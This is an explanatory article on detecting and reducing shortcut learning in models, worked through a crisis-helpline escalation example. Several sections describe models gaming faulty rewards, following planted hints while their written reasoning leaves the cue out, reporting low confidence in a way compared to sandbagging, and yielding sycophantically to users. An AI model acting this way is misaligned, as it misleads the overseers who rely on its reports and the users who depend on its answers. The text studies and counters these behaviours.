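Gradient-based saliency maps, which measure how much a slight change in each input would change a model's score, can miss the cue that decided the case. Suppose an alarm's score equals the strength of a cue, up to a maximum of 1, and the cue has a strength of 2. A slight change in the cue leaves the score at 1, so the map shows no influence, even though removing the cue would lower the score to 0.

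A map also shows where the model is sensitive, but it may not show what the model responds to there. For the cat with elephant skin, a network that used the outline and one that used the skin could both produce a bright patch over the animal. Likewise, a bright patch over the student's hands at Kenwood High School could not have shown whether the detector responded to the hand or to the crisp packet.

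One useful check on a saliency map is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map looks much the same, it reflects the edges in the picture rather than what the model learned.

*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a *neuron spurious score* to measure how much a single neuron depends on a spurious feature. The study found that networks only partly separate spurious features from others, and that the degree of separation differs between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Partial separation makes shortcuts harder to remove, because switching off a neuron that encodes both the background and the bird also damages the network's ability to recognise the bird.

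Another method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for signs that a model was answering without using the image. They reworded questions about the same image until they had two kinds of response. With some wordings, the model gave nearly the same answer whether or not it had the image. With others, when the image was missing, the model replied that it could not tell.

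On a radiology benchmark, simple linear probes distinguished the two kinds of response 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that used the difference between the two responses in a pair reached 96% to 97%, but a system in everyday use normally produces only one response. The labels are also a proxy for whether the model used the image, since a model can use an image and still give the answer it would have given without it.

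A probe is a trained model, so it can take shortcuts too. Ben-Levi and colleagues used reworded versions of the same question partly to stop their probes from relying on the question's topic or length.

### Committing to an answer early

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model taking a shortcut settles on its answer near the start of this reasoning and spends the rest justifying it.

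To measure this, they cut the reasoning off after each step and force the model to answer at once. They then calculate

confidence = Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over every possible next piece of text and *p* is its probability. This is entropy with the sign reversed, so it is highest when the model has settled on one continuation. Plotting confidence against progress through the reasoning gives a curve, and a large area under the curve means that the model committed early.

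Researchers tested three kinds of shortcut in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the first, the prompt included the correct answer and said that a Stanford professor believed it. In the second, the researchers trained models on maths problems whose question numbers were also the answers. In the third, the reward was faulty and, for maths, accepted any multiple of five as correct.

For the hints, a response counted as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. For the faulty reward, a response counted as a shortcut if its answer passed only the faulty check. On maths problems, the method separated shortcuts from honest reasoning with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.83 for the professor's hint and 0.86 to 0.94 for the question numbers. On programming problems, the AUROC was lower, at 0.64 to 0.71 for the professor's hint and 0.69 to 0.77 for the question numbers.

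Early confidence can also be a sign that a question is easy. For example, an escalation system should commit early when a patient describes a textbook stroke. Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult maths problems, so we can learn little from their maths results about false alarms on easy ones. The method would be more informative on cases where the deciding fact comes late or must be inferred from several others.

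Asking the models how confident they were did not work. On maths problems with the professor's hint, one such measure had an AUROC of 0.28, meaning that models tended to report less confidence when they took the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues compare this to "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. The models may instead have reported less confidence because they had not worked out the answer.

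### Whether models mention the cues they used

Reading a model's reasoning may not reliably reveal which cues it used. Asadi and colleagues report that, when the image was missing, models often described an image that would justify their answer and did not mention the patterns they had relied on. The researchers found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and descriptions of real images.

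Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning and look for mistakes, inconsistent logic or an intention to deceive. On programming problems with the answer placed at the start of the prompt, its F1 was between 0.22 and 0.38, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 for the early-commitment method. The low scores are only indirect evidence that the reasoning left out the cue, because GPT-4o could have overlooked a mention of it. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a monitor told exactly which hint to look for might do better.

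A model may write correct reasoning steps without using them to reach its answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, study this with very small models and arithmetic modulo 97, in which −1 is written as 96. For the problem 2 × 9 − 19, the model should write the step 18 − 19 and then the answer 96. If the researchers change the 18 to 50, a model that uses the written step will answer 31, while one that ignores it will still answer 96.

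When the written steps in the training data were nearly always right, the models learned to use them. Above a certain rate of errors, they learned to calculate the answer directly from the problem, and changing the written step hardly affected the answer. These models are far simpler than a chatbot, and the experiment does not test whether models mention misleading cues. But testers can use the same method on larger systems by editing a stated reason, letting the model continue, and checking whether the decision changes.

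### An order of tests for the helpline

Suppose the helpline replaces its keyword rule with a trained model that reads the whole message, and the manager worries that the model has learned the same rule. The easiest first step is to calculate the utility of every recorded attribute, including message length, time of day and the website a user came from, separately for familiar and new users. The utility of "hopeless" falls from 0.21 to 0.013 bits between the two groups, which would show the manager that the word means something different in each.

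Next, staff should score the model separately on crises without the keyword and on harmless messages with it. To find the missed crises, they have to read messages that the system left in the queue. If the model behaves like the keyword rule, a random sample of 100 such messages would include about eight crises among the new users but only about two among the familiar ones, so a small sample could easily give false reassurance.

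Partial-input tests come next because they need little writing. Testers can submit only the sentence containing the keyword, then the message without that sentence, and then an empty message. Escalating the first may be reasonable. The system should not leave the second in the queue if it describes a plan for tonight, and an empty message should lead to a question or a human check.

Paired tests should cover many different situations, not many rewordings of one message. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent pairs, its true error rate on such pairs could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which is 5% for 60 pairs.

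### Testing several cues together

A system can pass every test of a single cue and still fail when two occur together. Suppose the new model escalates every message with the keyword. It also escalates messages that describe a plan, unless they contain a reassuring detail such as a good night's sleep:

| "Hopeless" | Plan for tonight | Reassuring detail | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
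| No | No | No | Leave in queue | Leave in queue |
| Yes | No | No | Escalate | Escalate |
| No | Yes | No | Escalate | Escalate |
| No | No | Yes | Leave in queue | Leave in queue |
| No | Yes | Yes | Escalate | Leave in queue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Escalate | Escalate |

A tester who adds just one thing at a time to a plain message will see only the first four rows, where the model is always right. The model is wrong when a message contains both a plan and a reassuring detail, and adding the keyword hides the fault again. A fault of this kind may have made the crisis banner vanish when a message also contained normal test results.

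To measure it, testers can calculate the

interaction = selectivity for the plan with the reassuring detail − selectivity for the plan without it.

Without the keyword, the value is 0 − 1 = −1. A value of zero would mean that the reassuring detail did not change how much the plan counted.

Ten yes-or-no details in a message can occur in 1,024 combinations, too many to write by hand for every situation. But six well-chosen messages are enough to include all four combinations of any two details. If the model gets one of the six wrong, testers can change that message's details one by one to find out which caused the mistake.

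Tests of the model's internals are best done last, if the supplier allows them. A saliency map might highlight a greeting or spelling habit that nobody had listed as a possible cue. Testers can then write pairs of messages, one with it and one without, to see whether it changes who gets a call.

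## How reliance on one cue is prevented

Suppose the tests show that the helpline's new model still escalates almost no messages except those containing "hopeless". Its developers can change the training messages, change how the model learns from them, or keep the model and change what happens after it produces a score. Each option needs information that the original training lacked, such as which cases are exceptions, what the cue is, or a second source of evidence.

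### Balancing the data

The oldest remedy is to break the link between cue and label in the training set. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Developers could stop the background from predicting the bird by keeping only 56 pictures of each combination of bird and background, but this would discard 95% of the data. They could instead keep every picture and count each waterbird on land about 62 times as heavily as each landbird on land.

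This works only if someone has recorded the background of each picture and the data contain some exceptions. Giving the exceptions extra weight also achieves less than one might expect when a model can fit every training example. The linear models that Puli and colleagues studied would still approach the same max-margin solution as without the extra weight, because an example that counts 62 times needs a margin of only 1, like any other. Discarding the surplus pictures does change the solution, because exceptions then make up half of the set and are harder to memorise.

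Training on balanced data may still not produce a good model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Every patient with the condition had a chest drain and no other patient did. The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, and training on balanced data raised it to only 56.0%. Each test group had just 25 patients, so these figures are rough, but both are too low for clinical use. Drains no longer predicted the condition in the balanced data, but the collapsed lung was no easier to see.

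For the helpline, balancing all four groups would make the keyword seem uninformative, although it is a relevant cue. Balancing also changes how common crises appear to be. If developers raise their share from 10% to 50%, the model's odds will be nine times too high, and a message with a true 10% chance of being a crisis will score 50%. Staff who applied the 10% threshold to these scores would escalate messages with a true chance as low as 1.2%. Dividing the odds by nine corrects this.

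### Adding counterfactual examples

Developers can also create the exceptions that the data lack. A *counterfactual example* is a copy of a training case with one fact changed and the correct label for the new version. For the helpline, developers could remove the word "hopeless" from one copy but keep the plan for tonight and the label "crisis". In another copy, they could keep the word and remove the plan, which might change the label. Paired tests use the same kind of examples, so developers who train on these pairs need new ones for testing.

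To write such copies by hand, a person must already suspect a particular cue. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates the process for pictures. Given a picture of a goose, the method picks a similar class, such as coot, and searches for the regions whose removal pushes the model towards that class. It fills those regions with blurred or averaged colours and trains the model to still answer "goose". The search finds whatever cue the model currently relies on, so nobody has to name it.

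Chen and colleagues report that one pretrained image model improved by 5.7 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 18.0 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The method assumes that the unmasked part of the picture still justifies the label. This assumption is reasonable when a goose's head is masked, because its neck and wings are still visible. It could be dangerous for a triage message whose only sign of an emergency is in one sentence. Masking that sentence and keeping the label would train the model to escalate messages that show no sign of an emergency.

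### Why removing one cue can promote another

When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from their ambiguous pictures, the networks relied on size. Extending the two-weight model to three features shows why we should expect this. Suppose the features have sizes 3, 2 and 1 and all agree with the label in training, but only the smallest is relevant. The first training step sets their weights in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. If developers remove the largest feature, the remaining weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. When those two features conflict, the margin is proportional to −2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −3, so the model still follows the irrelevant feature.

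Chest X-rays contain many such substitutes. Fel and colleagues asked a language model to look for spurious cues, and it identified electrode leads, text markers and image borders as well as drains. Developers who remove one cue should therefore repeat the search for shortcuts on the new model, even if accuracy on the original conflict cases has improved.

### Training for the worst group

Balancing fixes each group's weight in advance. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues, who built Waterbirds, used it to find the model parameters θ that

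minimise, over θ, the maximum over groups *g* of the average loss(θ) in group *g*.

At each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model using the weighted loss. For example, if four groups start with equal weights, η is 1, and the losses are 0.1 for three groups and 1.5 for the fourth, the fourth group's share of the weight rises from 25% to 57% in one step. In ordinary training, waterbirds on land would have a share of 1.2%.

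Group DRO, which minimises the highest loss among the groups, requires a group label for every training example. It also fails when a large network memorises the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is little left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping. With such measures, it raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on their three benchmarks.

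Worst-group accuracy can be the wrong goal when the cue is relevant, and it makes sense only when the model has better evidence to use. Suppose the keyword were the only information the helpline had. Any rule that caught more crises without the keyword would also raise more false alarms on other messages without the keyword. Worst-group accuracy could be at most 50%, and only tossing a coin for every message would achieve that. With misses counted as nine times as bad as false alarms, the total penalty among the familiar users would be 900 units, compared with 225 for the keyword rule.

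### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's method needs far fewer group labels. Developers first train the network in the usual way and let it learn the shortcut. They then freeze every layer except the last, collect a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group, and run it through the frozen layers. Finally, they replace the last layer with a logistic regression fitted to the resulting features.

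The researchers reported that retraining only the last layer matched or outperformed more complicated methods on the standard benchmarks, with much less computation. It works when the earlier layers already represent the relevant factor, as they do with Waterbirds. If the network never learned to represent a factor, such as a specific plan, a new last layer can't use it.

Other methods try to work without group labels. "Just train twice" trains one model, finds the examples it gets wrong and gives them more weight when training a second model. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested this method on three artificial reasoning tasks in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, and it did not help. Its average robustness score was 19.0, compared with 19.4 for ordinary training.

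### Penalising the use of a named concept

If every waterbird in the training set is on water, developers have no exceptions to weight more heavily or retrain on. Fel and colleagues address this case with *reliance shaping*, which penalises a model for using a concept that developers specify.

At each layer of a network, a picture becomes a list of numbers, *z*. The developers average *z* over pictures with water and over pictures with land, then subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v* along which *z* tends to move when the background changes. In its simplest form, the penalty depends on how much the model's score *s* changes when *z* moves slightly along *v*:

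total loss = task loss + λ × the average of (∇*s*(*z*) · *v*)².

In the two-weight model, if *v* points along the salient feature, the expression in brackets is *w*₁ and the penalty is λ*w*₁², a ridge penalty on that weight only. This pushes training toward the weak feature even if no example contradicts the salient one. The salient feature remains in the input, so other parts of a system can still detect and use it.

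Fel and colleagues tested the method with 2,066 training pictures in which bird and background always matched. They estimated *v* from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without using the birds' classes. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, while versions of the penalty at the last layer reached 93% to 97.7%. Anyone who labelled those 64 birds could also have used them for last-layer retraining, so the result doesn't show that a penalty is the only solution.

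The choice of direction mattered more than the form of the penalty when the network's earlier layers were fixed. Using the difference between averages as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%. A direction taken from a classifier trained to detect the background gave about 80%, perhaps because the best direction for detecting a concept isn't always the one along which *z* moves when the concept changes.

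On the chest X-rays, a language model chose the concepts by rating 120 features of the image network on how spurious they looked, without labels for drains. In several versions, penalising the features it chose matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training. Using a language model reduces the need to know the cue in advance, but it could mistake a real sign of disease for a spurious one.

### Agreement with the user

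The same method can reduce *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to agree with its user. Fel and colleagues asked models factual questions, told them their answers were wrong, and counted how often the models changed their answers. A user's objection is some evidence of a mistake, so sycophancy resembles giving too much weight to one cue.

Sycophancy rose sharply during a late stage of training for OLMo 3, an open language model, but the researchers could not find the cause in individual examples. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the training examples to be sycophantic, and removing 30,000 suspect pairs of responses helped only slightly. One version of reliance shaping kept sycophancy near its earlier level while preserving most of the model's gains on general benchmarks, and it worked on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Two other versions failed, although they had worked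 on the bird pictures.

### Three ways around the penalty

A low penalty does not prove that a concept has stopped influencing decisions. In the bird experiments, Fel and colleagues found that three things could happen to the background inside the network.

Because the penalty covers only *v*, training can make the score insensitive to *v* while the earlier layers encode the background in a different direction. Recalculating *v* during training counters this. In one experiment, recalculating it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

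Training could also remove information about the background from the layer, which would keep the classifier from using it but also prevent a monitor from detecting it. This happened with versions of the penalty that multiply the score's sensitivity by the strength of the concept, because training can reduce that product by shrinking either factor.

The background could instead remain encoded in a form that linear detectors miss. Suppose a layer represents land as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and water as (1, −1) or (−1, 1), each equally often. Both backgrounds average (0, 0), and no weighted sum of the two numbers separates them. But their product is 1 for land and −1 for water, and later layers can compute it. The researchers saw this with older methods that try to erase a concept, not with the reliance penalties. After one such method, a newly trained linear detector had an AUROC of only 0.59 for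 the background, while a non-linear one scored above 0.98. Linear detectors could identify the background again two layers later.

Developers should therefore check both the model's decisions and its internal representation, using new detectors trained after the penalty is applied. Paired tests are still the more direct way to check decisions.

### Making a cue less convenient

Reliance shaping requires a named concept or a model to suggest one. *When Listening Becomes Easier* describes task scrubbing, a robot training method that needs only a label for each task. During training, a small classifier learns to predict the task from the robot's visual features alone, while updates to the visual layers make that prediction harder. Because the visual features keep shifting, the spoken or written instruction becomes a more reliable guide to the task. In simulations and on real robots, the method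 reduced reliance on visual cues and often eliminated it.

An equivalent for escalation is harder to design. Developers know which part of a robot's input to favour because the instruction should determine its task, but a triage message often contains relevant and misleading facts in the same paragraph.

### Scoring training examples by their gradients

Cao and colleagues look for training examples that promote shortcuts and reduce their influence. They calculate two quantities for each example. *A* is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the average gradient on a set of trusted examples, and a low value means that learning from the example does little for the trusted ones. *R* is the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer rather than the reasoning before it. With their settings, the score and the resulting weight are

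*S* = max(0, 0.3 − *A*) + max(0, *R* − 0.5), and weight = e^(−3*S*).

An example with *A* = 0.1 and *R* = 0.8 has *S* = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so it gets only 22% of its normal weight.

The method then changes the gradients, and this step looks questionable. When *A* is below 0.3, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the trusted direction. That makes sense when *A* is negative, because the example is then pulling the model the wrong way, but when *A* is between 0 and 0.3, it removes the part that would have helped.

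Cao and colleagues report improved robustness, but they used a model with only 3.2 million parameters and artificial tasks, such as deciding whether two numbers add up to at least 10 when the first number alone usually predicts the answer. The method also relied on 500 validation examples without the shortcut. A team with that many clean examples could simply retrain the last layer on them, so the method needs to outperform that approach.

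### Shortcuts in reward models

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, which learns to score responses from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. If people tend to prefer longer or better-formatted answers, the reward model may learn to reward length or formatting, and the chatbot may then learn the same shortcut.

*DynaCF*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), tests for this during training. It makes copies of the preferred response with the same content but plainer formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone. If the reward model's margin between the two responses changes a lot, the pair gets less weight:

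weight = max(0.1, 1 − average change in margin − a penalty for reversed preferences).

If removing the headings lowers the margin from 2.0 to 1.6, the pair keeps a weight of 0.6. The model never trains on the plain copies, which serve only as tests.

On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on easy cases hardly changed. Guessing between two responses gives 50%, so the smaller model rose from below chance to chance level.

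The timing of the weight calculation was crucial. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once before training, accuracy on the hard cases fell to 38.5%, below that of the unmodified method. A model that has not learned a shortcut cannot be used to identify the examples that will encourage it. The method also needs a list of surface features to neutralise, and an edit that accidentally removes useful content will make a good example look as if it encourages a shortcut.

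### No overall winner among post-training methods

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the training method affects how prone language models are to shortcuts. It compares supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, with two methods that learn from preferences. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse responses, while KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad. The researchers planted spurious correlations at rates of 10% and 90% in tasks that involved solving mathematics problems, following instructions and answering questions from documents.

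Performance often fell at the higher rate, but not always. The preference methods were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks with a lot of context. Escalation is more like these tasks, since the deciding fact may be anywhere in a long conversation, but the study did not test it. The penalty for unnecessary tool calls suggests that changing what training rewards may matter more than changing the algorithm. Prompting models to think harder was much less reliable.

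### Handover based on the state of a conversation

Developers can also reduce reliance on one cue without retraining a model. *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a customer-service system for a financial platform in which a single keyword is not enough to trigger a handover to a human. A language model reads the latest message and the conversation so far, and may propose a handover. Ordinary program code then decides whether to make it, using a stored record of how often the system has asked for clarification and whether the customer has already requested a person. The record resets when the customer changes the subject.

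A system with a keyword rule would treat "Which agent approved my transfer?" as a request for an agent. With a rule based on the conversation, the system can answer the question and still hand over to an agent if two attempts to help have failed. Designers have to decide in advance which events to count and how many should trigger a handover.

After launch, reviewers checked 1,508 sessions from each system and judged 89.52% of the new system's sessions correct, compared with 79.00% of the old one's. Customers reached the two systems by different routes, so their problems may have differed. The new system also retrieved information differently and could ask for clarification. Wu and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of handovers separately, so the results don't show that the handover rule caused the gain.

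The design has its own risks in emergencies. A person in crisis may send only one message, and a counter that needs several would respond too late. Resetting the record could also erase a warning that someone gave before changing the subject. A helpline would need to escalate immediately after one strong sign, while adding up weaker signs over the whole conversation.

Support staff who take over a conversation also mark what the system got wrong, which gives the developers new training examples. But these examples come mainly from conversations that reached a person, so they largely miss those the system should have handed over but didn't.

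### A threshold that changes as evidence arrives

Shaikh (2026) derives a rule for deciding when to hand over partway through a task in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*. A small language model starts writing an answer and can pass the task to a stronger model at any step. Let *B* be the current probability that the small model's answer will be right. It should hand over when

*B* < *q* − γ/*L* + (*T* − *t*)κ/*L*.

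Here *q* is the probability that the stronger model will be right, γ is the cost of handing over and *L* is the cost of a wrong answer. The small model is at step *t* of *T*, and each further step costs κ. The formula compares the expected cost of handing over, γ + (1 − *q*)*L*, with that of finishing alone, (*T* − *t*)κ + (1 − *B*)*L*. The threshold is higher when the stronger model is more reliable or more steps remain, and lower when handing over costs more.

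In Shaikh's simulation, *q* = 0.9, γ = 0.15, *L* = 1, κ = 0.002 and *T* = 40. The threshold falls from 0.9 − 0.15 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828 at the first step to 0.75 at the last. If the helper is always right and further steps carry no penalty, the formula reduces to 1 − γ/*L*, the handover rule that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used.

The same reasoning applies to a human helper. Suppose a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a handover and further steps carry no penalty. If counsellors are right 95% of the time, the system should hand over whenever *B* is below 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If a heavy caseload reduces their accuracy to 80%, the threshold falls to 0.75. Shaikh treats the helper's accuracy, *q*, as fixed, but in a busy service it would depend on how often the system hands over.

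### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares handing over now only with finishing alone, and leaves out the option of letting the small model write a little more and then deciding with better evidence. In the simulation, the small model started with a 60% chance of being right, well below the first threshold, so the rule handed over 62% of tasks at the first step. The rule reached 93.4% accuracy at a computing and handover cost of 0.129 per task. A rule that accounted for the value of waiting handed over only 40% of tasks and reached 96.0% accuracy at a cost of 0.111.

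Every version depends on a good estimate of *B*. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system requested help less often. A model that relies on a shortcut is likely to produce failures that look like successes, because its confidence can be high when the cue is present but misleading.

The test on real models used 257 programming tasks and a fixed threshold instead of the formula. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. With a threshold of 0.5, the system handed over 37% of tasks and solved 74.7%, while producing slightly fewer words and symbols in total than the small model alone. The larger model has more than four times as many parameters, though, so each word it writes takes more computation. It also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model had failed, so no handover rule could have solved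 those.

### Requiring two signals to agree

Another way to avoid depending on one signal is to add a second and act only if both are present. Among the helpline's familiar users, the keyword appears in 80% of crises and 5% of other messages. Suppose a second signal has the same rates and its errors are independent of the keyword's. Both signals then appear in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of crises and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of other messages. For 100 crises and 900 other messages, false alarms drop from 45 to about 2, but misses rise from 20 to 36 because a crisis message that lacks either signal is no longer escalated.

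Acting when either signal appears misses only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of crises but raises 88 false alarms. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 9, the total loss is 225 for using one signal, 326 for requiring both and 124 for accepting either. With these rates, requiring both is best only when a miss is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

These figures change if the signals share a cause. Suppose 4% of harmless messages quote song lyrics that set off both signals, and 15% of people in crisis write in a way that neither signal picks up. Each signal's own error rates stay the same, and its remaining errors are independent:

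| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, shared causes | False alarms, shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 20 | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| Both signals | 36 | 2 | 25 | 36 |
| Either signal | 4 | 88 | 15 | 54 |

Because the second signal mostly repeats the first, requiring both to agree now removes only 9 of the 45 false alarms, and accepting either one prevents only 5 of the 20 misses.

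A system that assumes its signals are independent will also be too confident. With one signal, the chance of a crisis is 64%. A second signal would raise it to 97% if the two were independent, but because they share causes, it rises only to 68%. Shaikh simulated a similar error by feeding correlated signals to a rule that treated them as independent. Total cost rose only slightly, from 0.153 to 0.158 per task, but the signals were only moderately correlated.

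A second signal helps little when it fails in the same way as the first. Two language models trained on the same records may have learned the same shortcut, so it is better to get the second signal from a different source, for example by asking the person who wrote the message.

### Evidence from live systems and from benchmarks

The customer-service comparison is the most direct evidence from a live escalation system, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the handover rule. Some indirect evidence comes from hospitals, where the revised Epic sepsis model seems to depend less on doctors' orders than the original did. But Epic made several changes at once, so we can't tell which one helped.

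The evidence for group DRO, last-layer retraining, reliance shaping and the gradient-based method comes from benchmarks and controlled experiments with bird pictures, X-rays, factual questions and artificial problems. For reward models, it comes from stored pairs of responses. These experiments can show that a method reduces reliance on a particular cue, but they don't measure how many more people in danger would reach a counsellor or how many more false alarms counsellors would have to handle.

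A helpline could compare the old and new versions by running both on the same messages, with the new version's decisions hidden from staff. One version can be better than the other only on messages where they disagree, so staff could judge a random sample of those without knowing which version had escalated each message.
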